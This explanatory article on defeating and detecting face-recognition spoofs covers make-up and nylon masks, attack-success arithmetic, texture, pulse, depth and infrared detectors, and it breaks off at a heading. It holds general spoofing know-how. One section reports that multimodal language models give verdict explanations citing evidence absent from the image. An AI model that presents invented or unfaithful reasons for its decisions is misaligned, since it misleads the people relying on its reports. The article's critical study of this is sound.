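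Make-up leaves few signs of spoofing because the face underneath is real. Ben-Gurion University's *Researchers Defeated Advanced Facial Recognition Tech Using Makeup* describes an evasion experiment in which the system recognised people in 47.6% of video frames without make-up, 33.7% with random make-up and 1.2% with make-up designed to prevent recognition. But a person walking past a camera appears in many frames, and a watchlist system may need to recognise them in only one. If 50 frames were independent, a rate of 1.2% per frame would give a 45% chance of at least one recognition. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so the real chance would be lower than 45%, but still above 1.2%.

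Researchers at Ben-Gurion and Tel Aviv universities also tested a fabric face mask with a printed pattern. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Researchers defeat facial recognition systems with universal face mask*, the system identified 3.34% of participants who wore it, compared with at least 83.34% with other masks. These percentages look like 1 and 25 people out of 30, so the test was probably small. This mask is easy to see, but an operator who treats every face covering as an attack will stop many honest people.

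### Three classes by cost and skill

The US Department of Homeland Security groups attack instruments by the effort they take. Paravision, which took part in its tests, lists the classes as follows:

- Class A needs little effort: the attacker holds up a photo on paper or plays an image on a screen.
- Class B needs more preparation and includes masks and cut-out photos.
- Class C is the most demanding, because the attacker needs special equipment or has to spend more money.

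The classes help an operator decide which attackers to prepare for. A building's side door may attract people with a photo on their phone, while a bank that allows large transfers has to expect someone willing to pay for a good mask. Instruments can also become cheaper over time. Printed nylon masks are now sold commercially, so a class assigned to them some years ago may overstate the effort they take.

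An attack of a higher class isn't necessarily more likely to succeed. An expensive mask may fool PAD but not look enough like the victim to pass the matcher.

### Measuring success against the whole system

The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impersonation attacks with one species of instrument that the whole system accepts. For a system with both PAD and a matcher,

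IAPAR = APCER × M

Here APCER is the share of attacks that PAD accepts as genuine, and M is the share of those that the matcher then matches to the victim. If PAD accepts 5% of masks and the matcher accepts 40% of those, the IAPAR is 2%, meaning that 20 out of 1,000 attacks succeed. Without PAD, the IAPAR of the same masks could be around 40%.

M, the matcher's acceptance rate, has to be measured on the attacks that got past PAD, because these may be better likenesses than the rest. Suppose testers present crude masks 900 times and good ones 100 times. PAD accepts 2% of the crude masks and 32% of the good ones, 50 in total, so APCER is 5%. The matcher accepts 30% of crude masks and 90% of good ones, which is 36% of all 1,000 presentations. Multiplying 5% by 36% gives an IAPAR of 1.8%. But 32 of the 50 presentations that passed PAD were of good masks, and the matcher accepts about 34 of the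 50, so the true IAPAR is 3.4%. A buyer who takes APCER from one test report and the matcher's rate from another can easily make this mistake.

Ibsen and colleagues collected accept rates from earlier studies of face matchers. These rates measure how often attacks succeed without a presentation attack detection (PAD) stage.

| Attack instrument | IAPAR |
|---|---|
| Printed photos and screen replays | Over 90%, with a few exceptions |
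| Faces printed on T-shirts | About 99% |
| Three-dimensional masks, earlier studies | Over 78% for most matchers, 65.7% for one |
| Custom silicone masks, false acceptance rate of 0.1% | Up to 28.2% |
| Custom silicone masks, false acceptance rate of 0.01% | The matchers stopped the attacks |

The studies set their thresholds in different ways, so small differences in the table mean little. The T-shirt figure also assumes that the attacker knows which photo the system will use for comparison and that the attacker's own face is hidden. If both faces are visible, the result depends on which one the software picks.

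The silicone result is encouraging, but it comes from masks of only eight people. If each mask counts as one independent trial, eight failed attacks are consistent with a true success rate of up to 31%. The gap between silicone and paper is still large enough to matter. In the earlier example, PAD let through 5% of printed photos, which gave an IAPAR of 4.5%. Because the matcher accepts 28.2% of silicone masks, PAD would have to let through 16% of them to reach the same IAPAR. An operator whose PAD misses a larger share of masks than prints may therefore still lose more money to prints.

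### Why a better matcher can be easier to fool

Ibsen and colleagues point out that matchers that perform better on genuine images seem easier to fool. One older algorithm resisted prints and replays better than its competitors, but it also rejected many genuine users at the same threshold.

The invented matcher from the ageing example (mean mated score 0.70, standard deviation 0.08, threshold 0.50) shows why. If printing and rephotographing a face lowers the score by 0.15, printed photos have a mean score of 0.55 and the matcher accepts 73% of them. A better matcher, with a mean mated score of 0.82 and the same standard deviation and threshold, gives printed photos a mean score of 0.67 and accepts 98%. If PAD accepts 5% of printed photos, the upgrade raises the IAPAR from 3.7% to 4.9%, even though the new matcher rejects almost no genuine users.

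A photo, screen or mask fools the matcher only if it closely resembles the victim. A better matcher is better at telling similar people apart, so it should give a lower score to a mask that resembles the victim only roughly. That may be why a stricter threshold stopped the silicone masks, although it does little against photos. An operator who upgrades the matcher should therefore repeat the spoof tests on the complete system, even if the PAD software hasn't changed.

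### Printed nylon masks

In September 2026, news outlets reported on stretchy nylon masks printed with another person's face. *Kominiarki wracają. Mogą oszukać systemy biometryczne* (Benchmark.pl, 2026), citing the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), reports that the masks can fool advanced biometric systems and are cheaper and easier to get than silicone masks. In *Ansiktsmasker kan true din digitale sikkerhet* (Forskning.no, 2026), an article NTNU produced and paid for, Professor Raghavendra Ramachandra says many recognition systems will struggle with masks.

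Ramachandra is a co-author of the nylon-mask paper by Manasa and colleagues, which is probably the research behind these reports. The researchers bought 28 masks, had 25 people wear them on the front and back of the head, and also put them on mannequins. They used an iPhone 11 Pro to film these attacks and 100 people showing their own faces. Taking five frames from each one- or two-second clip produced 51,218 attack images and 3,760 genuine ones.

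They then ran five published PAD methods, none trained on nylon masks, on the images. The table shows each method's BPCER, the share of genuine images it flags as attacks, at a threshold that lets through 5% of the attack images. Each figure is the average for four versions of the method, trained on different combinations of public datasets.

| PAD method | Worn on the face | Worn on the back of the head | On a mannequin's face |
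|---|---|---|---|
| CF | 1.9% | 7.8% | 29.5% |
| DGUA | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| FLIP | 10.4% | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| LMFD | 16.5% | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| GACD | 32.6% | 35.7% | 32.5% |

The best methods did well for detectors that had not been trained on these masks. DGUA stopped 95% of the attack images in every condition while flagging fewer than 4% of genuine ones. GACD's average covers large differences between its four versions. Their results for masks worn on the face had a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points, so the choice of training data determined whether the detector was usable or very poor.

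These figures are probably better than an operator would get with the same methods. The researchers set each threshold using the nylon masks' scores, while a working system's threshold is set before it encounters such a mask. At that earlier threshold, PAD might let through far more than 5%, or fewer. The study is also smaller than its number of images suggests, because the images come from only 28 masks, 26 of them with male faces, and frames from the same short clip are nearly identical. The back-of-the-head clips were filmed with the phone's rear camera and the genuine selfies with its front camera, which may explain some of the difference between those images.

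The paper doesn't measure whether a matcher would accept the masks as the people printed on them. At a threshold where PAD lets through 5% of attacks, the IAPAR could be anything from 0% to 5%. Nylon stretches, and the wearer's bones shape the printed face, so the likeness may be worse than that of a flat photo. The study supports the warning that some PAD methods have difficulty detecting nylon masks, but it doesn't show that the masks can open a phone or a bank account.

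### Attacks outside the laboratory

The AI company Kneron said in 2019 that a printed mask of another person's face had fooled Alipay and WeChat payment tablets and a Chinese border checkpoint, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Researchers* (2019). It also reported fooling a passport gate at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, though some other software resisted the mask. The News International's *Printed masks can be used to fool facial recognition systems, say researchers* carried the same account from the company.

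These were demonstrations rather than crimes. They show that the gate and the tablets could fail, but not how often, since a mask could make headlines whether it worked on the first attempt or the fiftieth. Johnsen (2026) writes in *Svindlere kopierer ansiktet ditt* that criminals who once wore masks to hide their identity now use them to steal someone else's. The number of criminals who do this is unknown.

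Operators can't simply count successful attacks, because the system records each one as an honest visit. A victim who later reports a theft usually can't tell whether the thief used a photo, a mask or a stolen passcode. Counting PAD alarms doesn't solve the problem either. If q is the share of presentations that are attacks,

alarm rate = q × (1 − APCER) + (1 − q) × BPCER

If PAD flags 1.05% of presentations, and tests put its BPCER at 1% and its APCER at 5%, the formula gives a q of about 0.05%, or one attack in 1,900 presentations. But if the true BPCER for this site's users is 1.05%, the same alarm rate means there were no attacks. The operator would need about 150,000 presentations known to be genuine to measure BPCER to within 0.05 percentage points. APCER is even less certain, because nobody can measure it for an instrument that only the attackers know about.

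Companies that investigate fraud often describe it in different terms, so their counts are hard to combine. Singal (2026) reports in *Beyond ‘deepfake’* that the identity-verification company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo have published a classification of selfie fraud to give the industry a common vocabulary. If companies adopt it, they could at least count photos and masks separately from injection attacks.

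## Detecting spoofs from an ordinary camera image

Passive PAD looks for signs of an attack in the images that the camera takes anyway, so the user doesn't have to do anything extra and the device needs no additional sensor. That suits a bank whose customers take selfies on their own phones. But the software can use only the image's pixels, which differ very little between a good printed photo and a real face.

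### From frames to a decision

The software first crops each frame. A tight crop leaves more pixels for the skin but cuts away clues such as the edge of a phone or the fingers holding a photo. *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators* (Khan, 2026) describes a small neural network designed for phones and similar devices. Its input is the largest central square of the frame, shrunk to 256 × 256 pixels, so some of those clues remain. After cropping, the software measures cues in the image, using fixed formulas or a neural network, and converts them into an attack score.

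If there are several frames, the software combines their scores. For example, if five frames score 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the average is 0.4 and the presentation passes. It would fail if the software used the highest score. Using the highest score catches a screen that reflects a lamp for only a moment, but it also causes more false alarms. If each frame of a real face has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold and the frames are independent, the chance that at least one of ten frames exceeds it is 9.6%.

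Researchers usually set the threshold on a separate part of the same dataset, often where APCER and BPCER are equal. They then report the mean of the two rates as a single figure, the average classification error rate (ACER). The half total error rate (HTER) similarly averages the share of attacks accepted and the share of honest users rejected. An ACER of 5% could mean that both rates are 5%, or that the system misses no attacks but flags 10% of honest users, so an operator should ask for both rates.

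### Texture, colour and frequency

Early detectors used fixed formulas to describe texture. The best known, the local binary pattern, compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and writes 1 for a neighbour at least as bright and 0 for a darker one. If the pixel is 90 and its neighbours are 95, 88, 91, 90, 70, 85, 99 and 92, the result is 10110011, or 179 in decimal. The software counts how often each of the 256 possible codes occurs, and a simple classifier learns which counts are typical of prints. Printer dots and paper grain change the codes, but making the whole picture brighter doesn't.

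Later versions separated colour from brightness and applied the same descriptors to the colour channels, because printers and screens can't reproduce every shade of skin. These methods worked on simple photo attacks but performed poorly with new lighting, new cameras and better spoofs. Khan compares published results on OULU-NPU, a dataset of prints and screen replays that 55 people recorded with six phones. Two texture methods from 2021 had ACERs of 14.8% and 9.9%, while Khan's network had 0.42%.

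Frequency methods use the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves of different widths. If a screen produces a moiré band every 20 pixels, a crop 200 pixels wide contains ten bands, and the transform shows a peak at ten cycles. A live face normally produces no such peak, although a striped scarf or window blinds can cause one. Prints may instead show a loss of the finest detail.

Shrinking the image can destroy these cues. An image can't show a pattern that repeats more often than every two pixels, so a pattern with a period of three pixels disappears or turns into a false, coarser one when the software halves the picture's width. Khan measured the effect of image size on ROSE-Youtu, a dataset of 3,350 videos of 20 people that includes prints, screens and paper masks:

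| Image size in pixels | HTER | Billion operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 7.70% | 0.04 |
| 128 × 128 | 1.64% | 0.16 |
| 256 × 256 | 0.82% | 0.64 |
| 512 × 512 | 0.61% | 2.56 |

Increasing the image resolution from 64 to 256 pixels removes almost nine tenths of the errors. Doubling it again to 512 quadruples the computation, and the gain is smaller than the variation between training runs. An app that shrinks selfies to save data could therefore weaken spoof detection considerably while the matcher still works well.

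### Motion

Optical flow is the distance and direction that each pixel appears to move between two frames. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 1 cm sideways, a nose 40 cm away shifts by 1,000 × 1/40 = 25 pixels, and ears 50 cm away shift by 20. On a flat photo facing the camera, every point shifts by the same amount. Points on a tilted photo shift by different amounts, but the shifts still fit the movement of a single flat surface. The software finds the flat-surface movement that best fits the optical flow and measures the remaining error, which is small for a photo and larger for a head.

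This cue disappears if neither the phone nor the person moves. Other early systems looked for blinks or lip movements, which a still photo lacks but a replayed video contains. Motion is therefore strong evidence that the camera isn't seeing a print, but weaker evidence that it isn't seeing a screen.

### A pulse from skin colour

Measuring a pulse from the colour of the skin is called remote photoplethysmography. It works because blood absorbs light, especially green light, and the amount of blood in the skin rises and falls with each heartbeat. A typical method has five steps:

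1. Track the face and select areas of bare skin, such as the forehead and cheeks.
2. Average the red, green and blue values over those areas in every frame, which gives three curves over time.
3. Remove slow drifts, and combine the curves so that changes common to all three colours, such as a passing shadow, cancel out.
4. Keep only frequencies between about 0.7 and 4 Hz, which correspond to 42 to 240 beats a minute.
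5. Look for a clear peak in what remains, and check whether different parts of the face share it.

Averaging many pixels makes such a weak signal usable. Suppose the pulse changes the colour by half a level on a scale of 0 to 255, and random camera noise has a standard deviation of two levels per pixel. Averaging 10,000 pixels reduces the noise to 2/√10,000 = 0.02 levels, far below the change caused by the pulse.

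Video compression makes this averaging less effective because it gives neighbouring pixels similar errors. It stores colour more coarsely than brightness, rounds off small changes and often copies whole blocks from the previous frame. If each block of 256 pixels shares one error, the 10,000 pixels hold only about 39 independent values, and the noise in the average is 2/√39 = 0.32 levels, almost as large as the pulse. Compression can also create a false pulse. Many video formats store a complete picture at regular intervals, and if they do so once a second, the small jump in colour each time looks like a heart rate of 60 beats per minute.

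Short clips cause a different problem, because a clip of T seconds can separate frequencies only if they are at least about 1/T Hz apart. That is 0.1 Hz, or six beats a minute, for a ten-second clip, and 30 beats a minute for a two-second clip. A two-second clip also contains only two or three heartbeats, which a slight nod can easily resemble. The clips in the nylon-mask study lasted one or two seconds, so they would have given this method little data.

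Khan's review confirms that pulse detection is sensitive to lighting, movement and video quality, and often needs longer recordings. Pulse detection is most useful against masks, which cover the skin, and less useful against replays, which may preserve a pulse. Dark skin reflects less of the light that carries the signal, so an operator should check whether a pulse test rejects dark-skinned users more often.

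### Learning from labelled images

Neural networks replaced fixed formulas by learning their own cues from examples. The simplest kind takes an image and returns p, the estimated probability that it shows a live face. With y = 1 for live images and y = 0 for attacks, the usual training loss is

L = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

For a live image, the loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.30 if p is 0.1. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. The attack score is 1 − p. The network can use any difference between the live and attack images, including the wallpaper if the live photos all come from one office.

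Pixel-wise supervision makes it harder for a network to rely on the background by training it to classify many parts of each image. DeepPixBiS, from 2019, divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid and learns to label each of the 196 cells as live or spoof. Wallpaper at the edge of the image no longer gives an easy answer for every cell, though information still travels between cells inside the network. In partial attacks, where someone covers only the eyes, for example, the cells that show real skin are wrongly labeled as spoof during training.

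Yaojie Liu, Amin Jourabloo and Xiaoming Liu (2018) replaced the yes-or-no labels with depth. For a live image, the network has to produce a face-shaped depth map, with high values at the nose and lower ones towards the ears. For a flat photo it has to produce zeros. If Dᵢ is the correct depth at position i and D̂ᵢ is the network's estimate, the loss over N positions is

L = (1/N) × Σ (D̂ᵢ − Dᵢ)²

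A 32 × 32 map gives the network 1,024 target values instead of one. To match them for a live face, the network has to find the nose, cheeks and chin and respond to the shading around them. The extra targets help less with attacks, because every flat attack has the same map of zeros, which the network can produce from a single clue. At run time, the average of the predicted map can serve as the score, since it is close to zero for a photo.

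Software estimates the depth values used to train the detector on live faces by fitting a standard three-dimensional face to each photo. The detector sees only a single flat image, so it infers depth from shading and texture and can be wrong. A rigid mask has the shape of a face, so training the network to output zeros for masks teaches it to recognise their material, which makes "depth" a misleading name for its output.

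Central-difference convolution, which Zitong Yu and colleagues introduced for spoof detection in 2020, changes how the network reads pixels. An ordinary convolution multiplies the values in a small window by a set of weights and adds them up. The new version mixes in the differences from the central pixel:

y = θ × Σ wₙ (xₙ − x₀) + (1 − θ) × Σ wₙ xₙ

Here x₀ is the central value, xₙ are the values in the window, wₙ are the learned weights, and θ sets the share of the difference term. Suppose all weights are 1 and eight pixels in a 3 × 3 window, including the central one, have the value 100, while the ninth has 104. The ordinary sum is 904 and the sum of differences is 4. If the room gets brighter and every value rises by 50, the ordinary sum rises to 1,354 but the sum of differences stays at 4. The fine grain of paper or skin is therefore easier to distinguish from the general brightness.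 In Khan's comparison, a 2024 network based on this idea had an ACER of 1.8% on OULU-NPU.

### Recent lightweight detectors

Khan's network starts from MobileNetV3, a standard network for phones. Khan replaces some of its ordinary convolution layers, which use the same weights everywhere in the image, with layers that calculate new weights for each location from the image content there. This lets the network treat a shiny forehead differently from the edge of a mask. It has 3.6 million parameters (learned numbers), judges a single frame and is trained with the simple live-or-spoof loss.

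Jabbar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Augmentation and Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Face Presentation Attack Detection*, use motion during training only. They first train a large "teacher" network on images and optical flow, and then train a small "student" network on single images to imitate it. The student's loss is

L = (1 − α) × CE + α × T² × KL

CE is the ordinary classification loss, KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and α is 0.7. Dividing both networks' raw outputs by a temperature T of 3 softens the probabilities. If the teacher's raw outputs are 4 for live and 0 for spoof, its probability of live is 98% without softening and 79% with it. The softened probability is visibly lower for images the teacher is less certain about, so the student also learns which images are difficult.

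| Dataset | Attacks | Khan's network | Student of Jabbar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay-Attack | Prints and screens | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OULU-NPU | Prints and screens | 0.42% | 0.35% |
| ROSE-Youtu | Prints, screens and paper masks | 0.82% | 0.81% |
| SiW-Mv2 | 14 types, including make-up and silicone masks | 3.11% | 5.78% |

The OULU-NPU figures are ACERs and the rest are HTERs. For each figure, the training and test images came from the same dataset. Shujaat Khan is an author of both papers.

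Replay-Attack, a dataset from 2012, can no longer separate good detectors, because eight of the 20 methods in Khan's comparison make no errors on it. Even if the test included all 1,000 of its attack videos and they were independent, zero errors would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 0.3%. SiW-Mv2 is more informative. Plain MobileNetV3 had an HTER of 5.93% on it, and Khan's change nearly halved that rate, although the result varied by about one percentage point between training runs.

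On ROSE-Youtu, Jabbar and colleagues' student model did slightly better than its teacher, with an HTER of 0.81% compared with 0.94%. In a dataset of this size, that is a difference of a handful of clips. Both did better than a network trained on images alone (1.47%), so the teacher probably helped. The student has probably learned details of appearance that often accompany natural movement. The researchers say that it implicitly learns to represent motion, but a single frame contains no motion to measure.

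### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start from a large network already trained on general images. Self-supervised vision models such as DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from unlabeled photos, for example by giving similar embeddings to two crops of the same photo. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn to match photos with their captions. Multimodal language models take a picture and a question and generate a text answer.

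Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack Detection*, compared ways of using such models. They tested 16 multimodal language models and the image-reading parts, or encoders, of 30 models on four datasets of prints and replays. These are the best results when the training and test images came from the same dataset:

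| Use of the model | What the developer trains | ACER |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model for a score | Nothing | 31.1% |
| Read its probabilities for "yes" and "no" | A small extra network | 16.2% |
| Use a frozen encoder | A linear classifier | 1.6% |
| Adapt the encoder | A classifier and small additions to the encoder | 0.3% |
| DeepPixBiS, for comparison | The whole network | 3.4% |

Simply asking a language model whether a face image is a spoof doesn't work. Several models scored about 50%, no better than chance. One had an average classification error rate (ACER) of 9.2% on one dataset and 47.3% on another, so success on a few pictures is little evidence that a model will work on others. Using the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of its written answer gives a more fine-grained score, but detection is still poor.

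With a frozen encoder, the developer leaves the large network unchanged and trains only a formula on its output. If h is the list of numbers that the encoder produces for an image, the probability of a live face is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

For a list of 768 numbers, training has to find only 769 values, the entries of w and the constant b, so it is quick and needs few images. The ACER of 1.6% comes from an encoder with 5.5 billion parameters, and the next best had 5.7%. General image training evidently captures much of the difference between paper and skin, but not in a form that a simple formula can fully use.

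Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the encoder slightly by adding the product of two thin tables to each large table of weights, which is itself left unchanged. For a table of 1,024 × 1,024 weights and a rank of 8, the thin tables have 16,384 entries, less than 2% as many as the original. With LoRA, CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder reached 0.3% error, although the best adapted encoders still averaged 19.8% on datasets they had not been trained on.

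*DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) adapts DINOv3 and replaces the usual classifier with a distance. The network learns one reference point for live faces, and the attack score is the distance between that point and the image's embedding, after both are scaled to length 1. The idea is that live faces resemble each other more than prints, screens and masks do. Training pulls live faces to within about 0.5 of the reference point and pushes attacks beyond 1.6, which correspond to angles of 29° and 106°. The approach isn't better in every setting. In the OULU-NPU test with new lighting and backgrounds, both of its error rates were 1.67%, compared with 0.4% and 0.8% for the best method in the comparison.

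CLIP can also classify a picture by comparing it with two text prompts, such as "a photo of a real face" and "a photo of a spoofed face". If the cosine similarities are 0.26 and 0.23, dividing the difference by CLIP's usual scaling factor of 0.01 gives 3, and the probability of a real face is 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 95%. Because a difference of only 0.03 produces such a confident result, developers normally train the model further on labelled faces. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tested one such method, FLIP, which had an ACER of 1.5% with images alone and 0.5% with guidance from text.

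### What each method costs on a phone

None of these studies gives timings from a phone. The two lightweight networks ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board for robots and cameras, and the large models ran on an H100, a data-centre processor. Entries marked "est." are calculated from the size of the image or network.

| Method | Billion operations per decision | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
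| Local binary patterns or Fourier transform | Under 0.01 (est.) | – |
| Pulse from ten seconds of video | Under 0.1, without face tracking (est.) | – |
| Student of Jabbar and colleagues | 0.22 | 19 ms on the Jetson |
| Khan's network | 0.64 | 26 ms on the Jetson, with a smaller image |
| Adapted CLIP ViT-B/32 encoder | About 9 (est.) | – |
| Teacher of Jabbar and colleagues, with optical flow | 357 | – |
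| Encoder of an eight-billion-parameter language model | 620 | 2 ms on the H100 |
| The whole language model | 44,676 | 515 ms on the H100 |

If a phone sustained one trillion operations a second, the arithmetic would take under a millisecond for the lightweight networks, about 0.6 seconds for the language model's encoder and 45 seconds for the whole model. Real times are longer because a processor also spends time moving data. On the Jetson, the lightweight networks took far longer than their arithmetic alone would take. The Jetson can draw up to 25 watts, more than a phone can sustain without overheating.

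Most phones don't have enough memory for the largest models. The student network takes up 13 MB, whereas a language model with eight billion parameters needs about 4 GB even at four bits per parameter. Sending the selfie to a server avoids this problem, but Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *MS-MFAD* that it exposes face images to interception or misuse. They propose smaller language models, with three and seven billion parameters, that could run on the user's device.

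Pulse detection needs little computing power, but the user has to hold still for perhaps ten seconds. A lightweight network is the obvious choice for an ordinary phone app, though an adapted CLIP encoder can probably run on a recent phone.

### Written explanations

Multimodal language models can give reasons for a verdict, such as glare on a screen or the edge of a mask. These reasons are useful evidence only if the features they cite are in the picture and the model based its verdict on them. Researchers have begun to check the first condition but have not shown that the second holds.

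One reason to doubt a model's explanations is how developers produce its training examples. In *From Intuition to Investigation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model that gives a quick answer and then examines the picture with tools, including local binary patterns and the Fourier transform. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the example analyses for about 16,000 training images, and the researchers told it what kind of attack each image showed. They discarded analyses that revealed this hint, and people checked that the analyses were logical, but the model still learned from explanations written to fit a known answer.

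Readers can find such explanations convincing whether or not they are true. Practitioners rated the explanations from Yu and colleagues' model 4.57 out of 5 on average for readability and reliability of evidence. Yu and colleagues say that their training data, which link each explanation to marked areas of the image, eliminate invented evidence. Three months later, Yu and You (2026) built on that method in *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing*, which has the same lead author. They found that their trained model rejected some genuine faces because of glare or print marks that weren't there.

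To reduce this, Yu and You had a second, larger model compare each explanation with the image. It awards 1 to 5 points each for real evidence, logic and correct use of technical knowledge, and real evidence counts for half of its judgement. The total reward during training is

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.5 × correct verdict + 0.4 × judgement

An explanation with a correct verdict, perfect logic and entirely invented evidence still scores 0.8 out of 1. On the dataset used for training, the ACER barely changed, going from 3.3% to 3.5%. The researchers also describe 94 genuine faces that the earlier model rejected for invented reasons and the new one accepted for reasons visible in the image. But they selected these cases because the new model got them right, so they don't show how often it still invents evidence. The judging model is also given the correct answer in advance and reads only the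 finished text, so its scores don't show what produced the verdict.

*Not Every Cue Is Evidence* (2026), a paper on manipulated face images, criticizes the wider field, arguing that rewards for good explanations leave room for plausible but unfaithful ones. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only their fine-tuned language model's decisions, not its explanations, but they recommend such models where people need a written justification, as in border control. The answers to their spoof questions were a single word or letter, which gave the model no examples of how to justify a verdict.

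A direct test of an explanation such as "glare from a glossy screen" would be to edit the glare out of the picture and see whether the verdict changes, then do the same with something the explanation doesn't mention. If only the second edit changes the verdict, the stated reason wasn't the real one. Without such tests, a bank employee who reads that explanation beside a rejected selfie should look for the glare, and should not accuse the customer of fraud because of the explanation.

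## Detecting spoofs with extra sensors, user prompts and camera checks

A spoof that looks like a live face in an ordinary selfie may still differ from one in its shape, how it reflects infrared light and how it responds to something unexpected. Depth sensors measure shape and infrared sensors measure reflection, while an app can test the response by changing the light or prompting the user. These checks don't help if the images didn't come from the camera, so the app also has to check the source of its data.

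### Depth

A structured-light sensor projects a known pattern of infrared dots onto the face and photographs it from slightly to one side. Each dot appears shifted by an amount that depends on its distance:

shift = focal length × spacing between projector and camera / distance

If the dot projector and camera are 2 cm apart and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a dot on a nose 40 cm away shifts by 50 pixels, and a dot on an ear 50 cm away shifts by 40. When someone holds up a screen instead, the dots land on the glass, so the sensor measures a flat surface whatever the screen displays.

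A time-of-flight sensor measures how long light takes to travel to each point and back. The round trip to the ear takes only 0.67 nanoseconds longer than the one to the nose, a difference that is hard to time directly. The sensor therefore emits rapidly flickering light and measures how far the returning flicker lags behind. At 100 million cycles a second, the signal from the ear lags 24° behind the signal from the nose.

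In either case, the software can fit a flat plane to the depth readings and measure how far the readings deviate from it. A photo might deviate by a millimetre and a face by two centimetres, so a threshold of one centimetre would separate them. A bent photo deviates more, so a stricter rule also compares the readings with the shape of a face. Depth cameras take many readings a second, and the user notices no delay.

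Time-of-flight depth data can expose a phone displaying a photo, according to *Biometrics Evaluation Centre (BEZ)*, Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences' page about the centre that ran the three-year ageing study. The page gives no error rates. Apple's Face ID also uses depth, according to Che's *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (2026). Depth checks should stop most prints and screens, which are the spoofs that matchers accept most readily, but a mask with the right shape can in principle defeat them.

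### Skin in near-infrared light

Skin colour varies between people mainly because of melanin, a pigment that has less effect at longer wavelengths. Scheer, Rohde and colleagues built a small sensor that uses this property, which they describe in *Customizable Presentation Attack Detection for Improved Resilience of Biometric Applications* (2024). The reflection curves of six standard skin types differ widely in visible light but converge above about 900 nanometres (nm). Beyond 1,200 nm, reflection depends mostly on the water in the skin, and the mask materials they measured reflect quite differently from skin.

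The sensor has LEDs of five wavelengths from 940 to 1,550 nm. Each flickers at its own frequency, so the software can separate the five signals from each other and from the room's light. If r(a) and r(b) are the amounts reflected at two wavelengths, their normalised difference is

nd = (r(a) − r(b)) / (r(a) + r(b))

Suppose skin reflects 50% of light at 1,020 nm and 10% at 1,550 nm, while a silicone mask reflects 45% and 36%. The normalized difference (nd), which is the difference between the two readings divided by their sum, is 0.67 for skin and 0.11 for the mask, so a threshold of 0.4 separates them. If the person steps back and both readings halve, nd stays the same. In practice, the measured nd values still shifted somewhat with distance, so the device also measures distance and discards readings taken outside its range.

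A measurement takes a few milliseconds. The range is only about 30 cm, because skin absorbs so much light at 1,550 nm that the signal disappears beyond that. The sensor also measures only one spot, about 1 cm wide in one version and over 5 cm in another. A small spot leaves most of the face unchecked, but a large one mixes skin with whatever is next to it. A camera that records these wavelengths across the whole face can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The silicon chips in ordinary cameras detect little light beyond 1,000 nm, so an infrared camera that uses one misses the most informative part of the spectrum.

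Scheer and colleagues show that a simple threshold separates skin from their sample materials, but they report no error rates. Their test on more than 300 people was still under way.

*Multispectral Biometrics System Framework* (2020) gives error rates for several kinds of sensor. The table compares the false alarm rate (BPCER) for ordinary colour images and one of the paper's near-infrared inputs, at a threshold that lets through 5% of attacks.

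| Attack | Colour, same dataset | Colour, different dataset | Near-infrared, same dataset | Near-infrared, different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 0% | 87.5% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Plastic mask | 0% | 11.7% | 0% | 12.2% |
| Make-up | 0% | 17.7% | 0.7% | 53.0% |
| Prostheses | 0% | 14.2% | 0.2% | 97.8% |

When the training and test images came from the same dataset, both kinds of image worked almost perfectly. On a different dataset, near-infrared was far better against printed photos, no better against plastic masks and much worse against make-up and prostheses. An operator who adds an infrared camera to stop photo fraud should therefore not assume that it also stops the other attacks.

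*Monocular Facial Presentation–Attack–Detection* (Hassani, Diedrich and Malik) proposes detecting spoofs from the pattern of near-infrared reflections in a single frame instead of measuring depth. This would suit phones and door cameras with room for only one camera.

### Coloured light from the screen

A phone without special sensors can still light the face with its own screen. The app shows a random sequence of colours while the front camera records how the face changes. If R is the skin's reflectance, A the room's light and L(t) the screen's light at time t, the camera receives

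I(t) = R × (A + L(t))

The software subtracts the constant part and correlates the rest with the sequence it sent. Suppose the red light follows the sequence on, off, on, on, off, off, and the camera measures relative changes of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1. The correlation is 0.99. A recording made under the sequence off, on, on, off, on, off would have a correlation of −0.33.

Six on-off steps allow only 64 sequences, but eight steps with four colours allow 65,536. At a quarter of a second per step, the eight-step check takes two seconds, and the user only has to hold still.

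Paper reflects coloured light too, so a correct sequence shows only that the light reached something in front of the camera at that moment. To recognise a printed photo, the software has to examine how the reflection varies across the nose and cheeks, and a mask can imitate much of that variation. Bright surroundings also weaken the signal. If the screen adds 20 lux to a face, that equals 7% of the light in a room at 300 lux but only 0.04% in sunlight at 50,000 lux.

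The vendor iProov uses this method in its Dynamic Liveness product. Che reports that it earned a certificate in 2024 from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, with a false rejection rate of 0.14% in the laboratory. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* gives a rate of 1.3% for a later test. Both rates are low, but the second is about nine times the first, so an operator can't rely on either to predict how often its own customers will be rejected. The certificate doesn't give separate figures for people with facial differences.

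### Prompts to blink or turn

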